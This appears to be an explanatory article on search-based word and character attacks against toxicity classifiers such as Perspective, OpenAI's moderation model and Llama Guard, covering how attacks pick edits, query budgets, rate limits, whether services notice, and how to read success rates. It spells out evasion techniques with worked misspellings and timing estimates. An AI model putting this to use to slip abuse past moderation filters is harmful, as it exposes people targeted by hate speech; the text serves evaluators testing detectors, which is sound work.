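# Search-Based Word and Character Attacks on Toxicity Classifiers, and What Their Success Rates Mean

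## Toxicity detectors and how search-based attacks test them

A toxicity detector is a program that estimates whether people would find a piece of text toxic, hateful or abusive. News sites use detectors to screen comments, and AI companies use them to filter training data and grade what their models write. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but Perspective will keep appearing in the literature because several of the best-known attack studies targeted it.

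People who want to post abuse have a reason to reword it until it gets past a toxicity detector. A search-based attack automates the rewording. A program makes a small edit to a toxic text, checks the detector's output, and keeps editing until the text passes or there are no edits left to try. Researchers use attacks such as HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextFooler to find out how easily a detector fails. They usually report a single percentage, the attack success rate, which depends on many choices, starting with how the detector's operator turns its output into a decision.

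### Scores, thresholds and flags

Most detectors output a number between 0 and 1, higher for more toxic text, but the meaning of that number varies. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built an early detector of personal attacks from about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, each labelled by at least ten crowd workers. When they trained it on the majority verdict, a score of 0.6 estimated a 60% chance that most annotators would call the comment an attack. When they trained it on the full split of opinion, the same score estimated that 60% of annotators would. Perspective's score is harder to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised it against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, so it corresponds neither to severity nor to how common toxicity is in real text.

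Using a detector's scores to flag comments requires a threshold, the score at or above which a comment is flagged. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because false alarms and misses were equal in number there, so the share of comments flagged matched the share that human annotators called attacks. At that threshold, 63% of the flagged comments were attacks, and the detector caught 63% of all attacks. On GitHub, a maintainer of the open-source detector Detoxify suggested starting at 0.7 and adjusting for how many errors of each kind the user can tolerate. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent comments, but it lets more abuse through and reduces how far an attacker must lower a comment's score to avoid a flag.

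Some services apply the cutoff themselves. OpenAI's free moderation model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category, such as harassment or hate, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta built for moderation, generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". Developers who want a score take the probability of the first token (the first chunk of text the model produces) and apply a threshold to it, according to the model's catalogue page, Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

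Detectors also change over time. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when outside researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer came out as toxic. An attack result against a live service therefore describes only the version running on the date of the test.

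### A detector small enough to check by hand

Take an invented detector with weights for only four words: "stupid" 1.5, "idiot" 2.0, "fool" 0.3 and "silly" 0.4. Every other word has weight 0. The detector is logistic, like the simpler of the models that Wulczyn and colleagues tried, which means that it adds up the weights and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = −1.4 + (sum of the word weights)

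score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The −1.4 is the bias, the starting value for a text with no weighted words. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags a text exactly when its word weights add up to 1.4 or more.

| Text | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a stupid idiot | 2.1 | 0.89 | flagged |
| You are a stupid fool | 0.4 | 0.60 | flagged |
| You are a silly fool | −0.7 | 0.33 | passes |

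The top line is a seed text, the toxic original that the detector flags and the attack starts from. The bottom line is an adversarial example, an edited seed text that the detector no longer flags. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the threshold as well as the edits. At a threshold of 0.7, a single swap would have been enough, and at 0.3 the detector would still have flagged the version with "silly fool".

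"You are a silly fool" is also milder than the original, and a reasonable moderator might let it stand. An adversarial example is any edited seed text that the classifier fails to flag. It is a valid success only if human readers still judge it toxic in the same way as the seed text. Some attacks don't change the insult at all. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives an example in which the classifier stopped flagging a sentence that called people imbeciles after the attack replaced "observations" with "terms".

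### From hand-made misspellings to automated search

The first well-known attack on a toxicity detector was done by hand, without a search program. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and altered the insults by doubling or swapping letters, putting a dot inside a word, or spacing the letters out. On 24 February 2017, the original phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Repeating a single letter lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%.

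They also tried the reverse, inserting "not" so that a phrase denied the insult. Those scores stayed between 65% and 84%, so Perspective treated a statement that someone is *not* an idiot as toxic. The invented detector fails in both ways. It has no weight for a misspelled "idiot", so misspelling both insults in the seed text lowers the score to 0.20. It also has no weight for "not", so "You are not a stupid idiot" scores 0.89, the same as the insult.

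Nine phrases are enough to show that the weakness existed. We can't calculate a success rate from them, because Hosseini and colleagues chose their edits to show a variety of errors and did not count failed attempts. They mention that Perspective was somewhat robust to *random* changes to toxic words, so some attempts must have failed.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, repeated the 2017 test on a larger scale. They called the misspellings "obfuscation" attacks and the negations "polarity" attacks. They took 24 comments from the same website and generated 1,000 random obfuscations of each at two strengths. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter strength and for 22 at the heavier. With a cut-off of 0.75, all but one of the comments would have passed on average. These averages don't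 show what share of individual variants got through, but they make it hard to dismiss the 2017 result as a lucky choice of phrases.

In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) inserted "not" before toxic words in 800 test sentences and found that Perspective was still vulnerable to negation. These errors are false alarms, in which benign text is labelled toxic. Search programs automated attacks that cause the opposite error, evasion, in which toxic text is labelled benign.

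From 2018, researchers developed general attacks on text classifiers that were later used against toxicity detectors. HotFlip used the classifier's internals to choose which character to change. DeepWordBug needed only the classifier's outputs to find the words that mattered most to it, which it then misspelled. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) credits these two with opening up character-level attacks. TextFooler followed, using synonyms instead of typos. All three are still useful for testing classifiers. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla classifiers, lists TextFooler among the standard baselines, and *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses it as one of four attacks to test a new defence.

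### The four parts of an attack

Write F for the detector, x for the seed text and x′ for the edited version. The attacker's problem is then:

Given F(x) = toxic, find x′ such that F(x′) = benign and every constraint C(x, x′) holds.

The constraints are meant to preserve the text's meaning. Without them, an attacker could trivially succeed by replacing the whole text with a harmless phrase such as "good morning".

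Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, showed that nearly every published attack combines four interchangeable parts, and built a software library on this scheme with 16 attacks from the literature. A goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. A transformation generates candidate edits, constraints reject candidates that differ too much from the original, and a search method decides which edits to try and in what order. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopted the same scheme. The scheme is useful to testers because two attacks with different names may differ in only one part, and a tester can then attribute a difference in results to that part.

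Most of the attacks in the library use a goal function that counts any change of label as a success. This works for a detector with two labels. But if a detector has separate classes for hate speech and merely offensive language, an attack could succeed by moving a text from one to the other, which wouldn't get it past a moderator. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, fixed this in ToxicTrap, a set of attacks designed for toxicity detectors. Its goal function requires the label "benign" or, where a detector can assign several toxic labels at once, requires all of them to be off.

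The two main kinds of transformation are character edits and word substitutions. Character edits insert, delete, swap or replace letters, sometimes with look-alike symbols, and rely on human readers still recognizing the word. Word substitutions replace a whole word with a near-synonym taken from a thesaurus, a language model's predictions, or a word embedding (which represents words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways). Paraphrasing is a third option, but it rewrites the whole sentence instead of searching through small edits.

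*RTD-Guard* tests only word substitutions, on the grounds that spell-checkers easily filter out typos. That may be true of systems that run a spell-checker first, but leaving out typos would have missed a large weakness in Perspective. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective against both word substitutions and typos, using hate speech written by language models. TextFooler's synonyms got 97% of the texts through, and DeepWordBug's typos got 78% through.

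The table lists the parts of five attacks. The first four follow the classification by Morris and colleagues, and the fifth, ToxicTrap, is the version that Bespalov and colleagues recommend.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | word swap chosen by gradient | similar embedding, same part of speech, cap on words changed | beam |
| DeepWordBug | character edits | cap on number of character edits | greedy, by word importance |
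| TextBugger | character edits | similar sentence encoding | greedy, by word importance |
| TextFooler | nearby word in an embedding | similar embedding and sentence encoding, same part of speech | greedy, by word importance |
| ToxicTrap | character edits and nearby words | similar sentence encoding, same part of speech, at most 10% of words changed | greedy, by word importance |

A sentence encoding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. Requiring the original and altered sentences to have similar encodings is an automatic substitute for asking a person whether the meaning stayed the same.

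With the same detector and seed text, an attack can succeed under one set of constraints and fail under another. Replacing "stupid idiot" with "silly fool" changes two words out of five, a perturbation rate of 40%, so ToxicTrap's limit of 10% would rule it out. Even a looser rule that allowed one changed word would make the attack on the invented detector fail for this seed text. No word has a negative weight, so the best single replacement is to swap "idiot" for a word of weight 0, which leaves the score at 0.52.

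Attacks need a search method because there are too many candidates to test them all. If each word in a twenty-word comment has 20 possible substitutes, there are about 3 × 10^26 versions of the comment. A greedy search with word importance ranking tests only a tiny fraction of them. It ranks the words by how much the detector's output changes when each one is removed or masked. It then goes down the list, keeping the best substitute for each word, and stops once the text passes. On the seed text it would start with "idiot", the stronger of the two insults. For the twenty-word comment, it needs 20 trials to rank the words and at most 400 to test the substitutes.

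However, a greedy search can miss edits that only work in combination. Alsmadi and colleagues report that HotFlip's developers considered beam search the better choice, since it keeps several partly edited versions at once. Bespalov and colleagues compared greedy, beam and genetic search on toxicity detectors and favoured greedy.

### Access and the basic success rate

The attacker's access to the detector determines which search methods are possible. With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. With score-based access, the attacker can submit text and read a numerical score. With decision-only access, also called hard-label access, the attacker learns only whether the detector flagged the submitted text. Surveys often group the last two as "black-box" attacks,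 although they differ greatly in difficulty. Hosseini et al. and Shen et al. both had score-based access.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is in its basic form a simple fraction:

ASR = (seed texts for which the attack finds a version that passes) / (seed texts attacked)

Suppose a tester starts with 250 toxic comments and the detector flags 200 of them. Those 200 are the seed texts. If the attack alters 150 of them so that the detector no longer flags them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 150/200, or 75%. The 50 comments that the detector missed are not counted, because there was nothing to evade. Bespalov and colleagues likewise attack only toxic texts that the detector had classified correctly. The ASR doesn't measure how many tries each success took or whether the altered text was still abusive.

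Some published success rates count attacks on harmless text as well as on flagged toxic text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 7,400 comments from a Jigsaw dataset and report success on 5,026 of them (67.9%) against a detector based on the language model BERT. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were originally toxic, so at least 4,443 of the successes started from harmless comments. The 67.9% therefore mostly measures how easily the attack could produce false alarms.

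## What an attacker can see, and how many tries they get

The same detector can be very easy for one attacker to fool and very hard for another, depending on what each can see. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard 3 has its weights and can compute gradients, while someone posting on a forum that runs it learns, at most, whether the post went up. An evaluator should therefore decide which attacker they are worried about and work out what that attacker can see.

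### Detectors that anyone can download

Detoxify, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open-weight models: their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run them. Shen and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 62 English-language hate speech detectors with a combined 98,861 downloads in one month. An attacker with a local copy has white-box access and can make unlimited queries (a query is one submission of a text to the detector).

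An attacker with white-box access to a copy of a model has the same access to a platform's detector only if the platform runs that model unmodified. The attacker would need to know which model and version the platform uses, and the threshold it sets. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, they would also need the prompt, because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the operator defines the banned content in a prompt when running the model. Changing the prompt therefore changes the classifier, even if the weights stay the same.

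The model is also only one part of a moderation system, and some inputs never reach a model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Meta, stresses that other software usually processes the input before the model and the output after it.

White-box tests are still worth running on a detector you operate yourself, because you already have the weights and attackers may eventually learn which model you use. To cover the worst case, these tests should include attacks that need only scores or decisions as well as gradient-based ones. Someone with the weights can run them all, and searches that use only scores or decisions sometimes find edits that gradient-based attacks miss.

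### Public services that return scores

Score-based access mostly comes from public moderation services. One of these, Perspective, is now a poor choice for a new evaluation. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026, and testers who already have a key have only until 31 December to finish.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive can show whether Perspective scored a seed text above a given threshold, but it can't guide a search because every edited version is a new text that needs its own score. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers.

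OpenAI's current moderation model is omni-moderation. OpenAI's model page, *omni-moderation*, lists two names developers can use to call it. The name "omni-moderation-latest" points to whatever version OpenAI is currently serving, while "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" is the only fixed snapshot available. Testers should use the snapshot, so that an upgrade can't change the detector halfway through a study, and record its name with their results.

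The snapshot may not remain available. OpenAI shut down the previous generation, text-moderation, on 27 October 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page. Shen and colleagues had attacked text-moderation in HateBench, so nobody can now rerun that part of their study on the original model. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, where the latest notice dates from 10 November 2026, includes no moderation model.

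A public service can also give an attacker more information than the platform using it intends. Suppose a site screens comments with omni-moderation but never shows the scores. An attacker with their own free API key can submit the same comment to the same model and read the score, though they still have to guess the site's threshold and any other checks. Score-based access is therefore a realistic assumption for a site like this, but much less so for a platform with a private model.

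Models that outsiders can't query may be common. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that outsiders could generally either query the model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. The survey covered AI in general, so it doesn't show how many moderation systems fall into each group.

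### What a person posting on a platform sees

The clearest case of decision-only access is a site that reacts as soon as someone presses "submit". For example, a plugin for the forum software Discourse checks posts with Perspective and notifies a user who tries to submit a toxic one. The user learns immediately whether that particular text was flagged, which is the feedback decision-only attacks assume.

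Systems on large platforms are harder to observe. Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine-learning system "invisible" when ordinary users can't easily tell what it is doing. Users may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. Any feedback may arrive after a long and unpredictable delay, and other systems may have influenced it.

Their example is Facebook's anti-spam system. They write that most papers on evading such a filter assume a single classifier that uses only the content of a post and either blocks or allows it, and that the person posting can readily see the result. They also describe papers in which the attacker can send the model unlimited requests.

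If a post disappears after two days, a classifier may have flagged it, or a human moderator may have removed it after a complaint. A post that stays up may have passed the classifier or may not have been checked yet. A search program that treats each outcome as the classifier's verdict will sometimes keep a useless edit and discard a good one. A decision-only test with instant, reliable answers therefore gives the attacker better information than a platform like Facebook would, and its success rate is better read as what an unusually well-informed poster could achieve there.

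### How long a search takes

Every query takes time. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reproduced HateBench in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They kept to 60 requests a minute for Perspective and 10,000 tokens a minute for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which are close to the free-tier limits. They also attacked TweetHate, an open-weight detector, on their own hardware. The table gives their averages per seed text, over the same 120 texts that Shen and colleagues used.

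| Attack | Perspective | omni-moderation | TweetHate (local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 18 queries, 19 s | 13 queries, 14 s | 14 queries, 17 s |
| DeepWordBug | 120 queries, 120 s | 106 queries, 171 s | 83 queries, 0.9 s |
| TextBugger | 183 queries, 183 s | 185 queries, 191 s | 127 queries, 1.8 s |
| TextFooler | 322 queries, 321 s | 310 queries, 349 s | 207 queries, 2.4 s |
| TextFooler, restricted | 450 queries, 449 s | 435 queries, 411 s | 241 queries, 3.0 s |
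| PWWS | 511 queries, 499 s | 502 queries, 402 s | 456 queries, 4.7 s |

The restricted version of TextFooler may not change words that name an identity group, which helps keep the target of the hate speech the same. On Perspective, this restriction raised the average number of queries from 322 to 450. If a tester tightens the constraints but keeps the same query budget (the largest number of queries allowed for each seed text), the success rate will therefore fall both because fewer word changes are allowed and because more attacks run out of queries.

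In the original study, TextFooler needed an average of 329 queries on Perspective and took 38 seconds. That is more than eight queries a second, and Becker and colleagues infer that Shen and colleagues had a higher quota. At one request a second, the arithmetic is:

329 queries × 1 second = 329 seconds = 5 minutes 29 seconds

The same search takes nearly 11 hours for all 120 seed texts, but a tester can leave it running overnight. Someone who wants to post one insult might find five and a half minutes a long time, when misspelling a word by hand takes a few seconds. If a platform took an hour to show the outcome of each post, 329 tries in sequence would take almost two weeks.

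OpenAI's model page lists three limits for free accounts: 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute. Which one matters depends on the length of the text. With a 100-token comment, the token limit allows 100 queries a minute, so a 310-query search takes about three minutes. With a 20-token comment, the token limit would allow 500 queries a minute, but the request limit allows only 250. The daily limit allows 16 searches of 310 queries. Becker and colleagues put up to 32 texts in a single request, which saves requests but not tokens.

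Customers who pay more get much higher limits. The top tier on the model page allows 500,000 tokens a minute, fifty times the free allowance, and the 310-query search on a 100-token comment would use less than four seconds' worth of it. (That table may be out of date. It has five numbered paid tiers, while OpenAI's guide to rate limits has three, called Build, Launch and Grow. Testers should go by the limits page of their own account.)

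With a quota that large, the attack's speed also depends on which queries have to wait for earlier answers. In a greedy search, the program can send all the word-ranking queries at once because they don't depend on each other, but it has to settle the first word's substitute before it can choose the second's. Rate limits therefore slow an attacker with a free key considerably but barely affect one with a large paid account.

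Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers studying black-box evasion tend to assume an impractical number of queries, but that the threat is still real because some attacks need few queries. An attacker can also do most of the searching on a surrogate model, a local imitation of the target, and send the target only the finished text.

It makes sense for evaluators to fix the query budget before the test and to report results at several budgets. Most of the attacks in the reproduction needed more than 100 queries on average, so limits of 100 and 1,000 could make the same detector look very different. A budget of one or two queries is closer to what a poster on a large platform has, while a budget in the hundreds suits someone with a key to the detector the platform uses.

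### Whether anyone notices

A search is easy to spot because it submits many nearly identical texts. The texts in HateBench average 66 words, and changing one word leaves the other 65 intact. An account running TextFooler at one request a second would submit over 300 such variants in under six minutes, and the detector would flag many of them. An ordinary user whose comment is rejected might reword it two or three times. A service could catch the search by comparing each submission with the account's recent ones and counting the near-matches.

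Detecting an attack from near-duplicate comments is easier for a platform than for the company behind a moderation API, because the platform knows which account wrote each comment. The API company may receive a whole site's comments through one key, including jokes and slogans that hundreds of people have copied, so near-duplicates are a weaker sign of an attack.

There is little evidence that services watch for near-identical queries. Shen and colleagues say that making many queries raises an attacker's risk of exposure, which is one reason they give for using surrogate models, but they did not measure the risk. In its moderation guide, OpenAI suggests that developers use the results for "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content". A developer who did this would probably catch a search on their own site, because so many of the variants trigger a flag. The guide doesn't describe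 any check by OpenAI for near-identical queries to its moderation endpoint.

The reproduction gives a rough indication of whether a service would notice an attack. Based on the averages in the table, six attacks on 120 seed texts come to about 190,000 queries to Perspective, nearly all of them variants of the same few hateful passages. Becker and colleagues mention no warning or suspension. That is weak evidence that services miss such attacks, because the paper may have left out a warning or suspension, and Jigsaw had less reason to police a service it was about to close. But it is enough reason for an evaluator not to assume that a service would notice. Operators who rely on monitoring can test it by replaying the log of a search through their own system and checking whether and when it raises an alarm.

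### Whether posters use these attacks

Shen and colleagues simulated their hate campaigns, and so did Becker and colleagues. The closest real case in HateBench is GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notorious section of the forum 4chan. Bots used it to publish 15,000 posts in a day, about a tenth of the day's total. The bots automated the writing and posting of abuse but did not search for edits that would get past a detector.

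Research in other areas of security points the same way. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the few recorded failures of machine-learning systems "in the wild" came from attackers who guessed or followed crude rules of thumb. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as "real-world" and separates out those that academics staged without malice, sometimes against live systems.

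None of these works reports a poster using a search-based attack on a live platform. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A successful attack looks to the platform like any other post that passed the detector, and outsiders can't inspect the logs that would show the failed attempts.

Posters are known to misspell words and avoid certain phrases, and neither requires a search program. An evaluation meant to reflect ordinary abuse should therefore include a test without feedback, in which the evaluator applies a fixed set of misspellings to every seed text, submits each result once, and counts how many pass. If most pass, a poster could evade the detector without any practice queries.

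## Attacks that use the detector's gradients

An attacker who has a detector's weights can estimate the effect of every possible single-character or single-word swap with one calculation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this. Without the weights, an attacker has to find good edits by trial and error, submitting one version after another.

### How HotFlip picks a swap

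A character-level classifier first turns each character into a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character's own symbol is 1, and the rest are 0. Replacing symbol a with symbol b therefore changes two entries, a's from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1.

The loss, J, measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. For a toxic text, the loss rises as the toxicity score falls, so the attacker wants to raise it. The gradient of J contains a partial derivative for every entry, which is the rate at which J changes as that entry grows. Since a swap lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, its estimated gain at position i is the difference between two partial derivatives:

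gain(i, a → b) = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

HotFlip chooses the swap with the largest gain. Finding it requires one forward pass (running the text through the network) and one backward pass (working back from the loss to the gradient). Testing every swap in a 100-character comment, with an alphabet of 96 symbols, would take 100 × 95 = 9,500 forward passes.

The same method works on the invented detector if each one-hot vector has an entry for every word instead of every character. It is simplest to track z, which is the log-odds that the text is toxic and which the attacker wants to lower. Because z is a plain sum of word weights, its partial derivative for each word is that word's weight:

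idiot → fool: 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.7

stupid → silly: 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1

These estimates of z are exact. Making both swaps takes z from 2.1 to −0.7, and the text passes. Estimates of the loss are not exact even here, because the loss doesn't change linearly with z. For "idiot" to "fool", the estimated rise in loss is 0.19, but the actual rise is 0.40. The gradient still gives the correct ranking of the two swaps.

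### Several edits, and edits to whole words

Many texts need more than one swap. After each swap, HotFlip recalculates the gradient on the edited text and adds the new estimated gain to the earlier ones. Its beam search keeps the b sequences of swaps with the highest totals. With b = 10 and a limit of five swaps, the search takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Measuring every swap exactly at each stage would take about 10 × 5 × 100 × 96 = 480,000 forward passes.

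HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as a series of swaps. Inserting an "x" after the "d" in "idiot" pushes three letters to the right, so it counts as four swaps: "i" to "x", "o" to "i", "t" to "o", and a blank to "t". HotFlip adds up the four gains and divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, so that an edit doesn't score higher merely because it changes more positions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news stories by topic. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary. For more than 90% of the stories, HotFlip found a version that the classifier put in the wrong category with at least 90% confidence.

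Word swaps need stricter rules because they can easily change a text's meaning. On the invented detector, replacing "idiot" with "genius", which has a weight of 0, lowers z by 2.0, so an unrestricted search would choose "You are a stupid genius" over "You are a stupid fool". The word version of HotFlip requires the two words to have similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech. It also leaves common function words alone and doesn't swap a word for another form of itself.

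With these rules and one or two swaps per sentence, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The rules may explain this low rate as much as the classifier does.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

A partial derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, but a swap changes an entry from 0 to 1. In a deep network, the output may not change at a steady rate between those values, and changing one word can alter how much the others matter.

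Suppose the invented detector used only the largest word weight instead of adding the weights, much as max pooling does in many neural networks. The seed text would then have z = −1.4 + 2.0 = 0.6. According to the gradient, swapping "idiot" for "fool" should lower z by 1.7, to −1.1, which would get the text past the detector. But "stupid" now has the largest weight, so z falls only to 0.1 and the detector still flags the text. The gradient for "stupid" was zero before the first swap, but it is no longer zero when HotFlip recalculates it. Replacing "stupid" with "silly" then lowers z to −1.0.

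In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how much these errors matter on a real toxicity model. They trained a character-level detector on Wikipedia comments and counted how many swaps each search needed to change the detector's classification of toxic comments. They wanted the attacks as training data for a second network that would imitate HotFlip. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, so the table also gives averages that exclude them.

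| Search | Swaps, all comments | Swaps, without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

HotFlip+ uses the gradient only to shortlist altered versions of a comment, then runs those through the detector and keeps the ones with the lowest actual toxicity scores. Compared with HotFlip with a beam of 10, it needed 29% fewer swaps but took nearly three times as long per attack. A wider beam helped mainly with the repeated profanities. For the other comments, a beam of 1 did almost as well as a beam of 10.

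Character swaps are also harder to evaluate on modern detectors, because BERT and most other transformers read subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Changing one letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently, for example into three tokens instead of one. The difference of two derivatives estimates the effect of swapping one token for another, so it no longer gives an estimate for a misspelling.

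Attacks that swap tokens directly can have the opposite problem. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attack that picks the tokens "jui" and "cy". They spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens from the ones the attack chose. This affected only about 2% of tokens, and the texts generally still fooled the model. Testers should still calculate success only after converting the tokens to text and back, as Guo and colleagues did, because a poster can submit only text.

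### TextBugger on toxic comments

An attack can handle misspellings by using the gradient to choose a word and then trying several edits to it, as the white-box version of *TEXTBUGGER* does (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018). It ranks the words by the derivative of the classifier's confidence with respect to each one. A greedy search then goes down the ranking and makes the best of five kinds of edit to each word. The attack fails if the sentence encoding drifts too far from the original.

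For "idiot", the five edits could be:

- inserting a space: "id iot"
- deleting a letter: "idot"
- swapping two neighbouring letters: "idoit"
- substituting a look-alike character or a nearby key: "idi0t"
- substituting a word with a similar embedding: "fool"

On the invented detector, each misspelling lowers z by 2.0, while substituting "fool" lowers it by 1.7. TextBugger would therefore misspell "idiot" first. The text would still be flagged at z = 0.1, so TextBugger would also misspell "stupid", after which the detector would no longer flag the text.

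Li and colleagues tested this attack on toxic-comment data from a Kaggle competition, using 12,630 toxic and 12,630 non-toxic comments. They trained three classifiers: a logistic regression, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM (a network that reads words in sequence). For comparison, they adapted FGSM and DeepFool, two gradient attacks designed for image classifiers. Both use the gradient to shift the words' embeddings, then replace each shifted embedding with the nearest real word.

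| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Random edits | FGSM | DeepFool | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.5% | 1.4% | 33.9% | 29.7% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
| CNN | 93.5% | 0.5% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| LSTM | 90.7% | 0.9% | 28.6% | 30.3% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

The comments averaged 55 words, so TextBugger typically changed about six. Random edits to 10% of the words almost never worked, which suggests that TextBugger succeeded because of its choice of words and edits, not because these classifiers were fragile in general.

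The success rates against these 2018 models shouldn't be applied to current detectors. The models used a fixed dictionary, and Li and colleagues explain that a deliberate misspelling turns an important word into an "unknown" one. A subword tokenizer instead breaks the misspelled word into pieces, and a transformer may still recognise the insult from the pieces and the context. TextBugger also counts any change of label as a success. Half of the dataset was non-toxic, so the figures may include false alarms as well as evasions.

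### Gradient attacks on transformers

Guo and colleagues designed their attack, GBDA, for transformers. It adjusts the probability of every token at every position instead of choosing one swap at a time. At first, nearly all the probability is on the original tokens. The attack feeds the model a weighted blend of token embeddings, so it can use the gradient to improve the probabilities step by step. Penalties discourage unnatural wording and changes of meaning. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities and checks whether the model misclassifies any of them.

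GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT news-topic classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, taking about 20 seconds per text. It can only replace tokens, so it can't test whether inserting or deleting a word would fool the classifier.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to propose substitutes, then chooses the positions and the substitutes together. The attack treats each yes-or-no choice as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts the numbers with the gradient, and samples edits from them. Against a BERT model that classified film reviews, with changes limited to a quarter of the text, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the word version of HotFlip. A2T (Yoo and Qi, 2021) is a lighter method that uses gradients to rank the words and reduce the computation needed for adversarial training.

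Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested their attack, PGD BERT-Attack, on toxicity detectors in 2025, which Guo and colleagues and Hou and colleagues had not done with theirs. The attack moves the token embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, then replaces them with the nearest valid tokens. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, they report success rates of 69.1% against BERT, 60.8% against RoBERTa (a later model of similar design) and 80.5% against Llama Guard 2.

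As with their Jigsaw results, the headline rates count both evasions and false alarms. About half of the 7,400 ToxiGen statements they attacked for BERT and RoBERTa were toxic. They describe the resulting adversarial examples as 11% toxic for BERT and about 45% toxic for RoBERTa. If those shares refer to the successful attacks, the attack got roughly 15% of the toxic statements past BERT and 55% past RoBERTa. RoBERTa would then be much easier to evade than BERT, even though its headline rate is lower.

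Furniturewala and Zubiaga also say the attack reduced the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers to "near-zero accuracy". They measured that accuracy on examples that had already fooled the classifier, so it would be close to zero even if few attacks had succeeded.

### Whether a white-box result is an upper bound

Li and colleagues write that white-box attacks "can expose a model's worst case vulnerabilities". *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), a study of hate speech detectors, repeats the claim. This doesn't imply that the white-box success rate is the highest any attacker could achieve.

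An evaluator would like to know the share of seed texts for which at least one allowed edit gets past the detector. Each success proves that such an edit exists for one text, but a search can fail to find an edit that exists. Any attack success rate, white-box or not, is therefore a lower bound on the true share.

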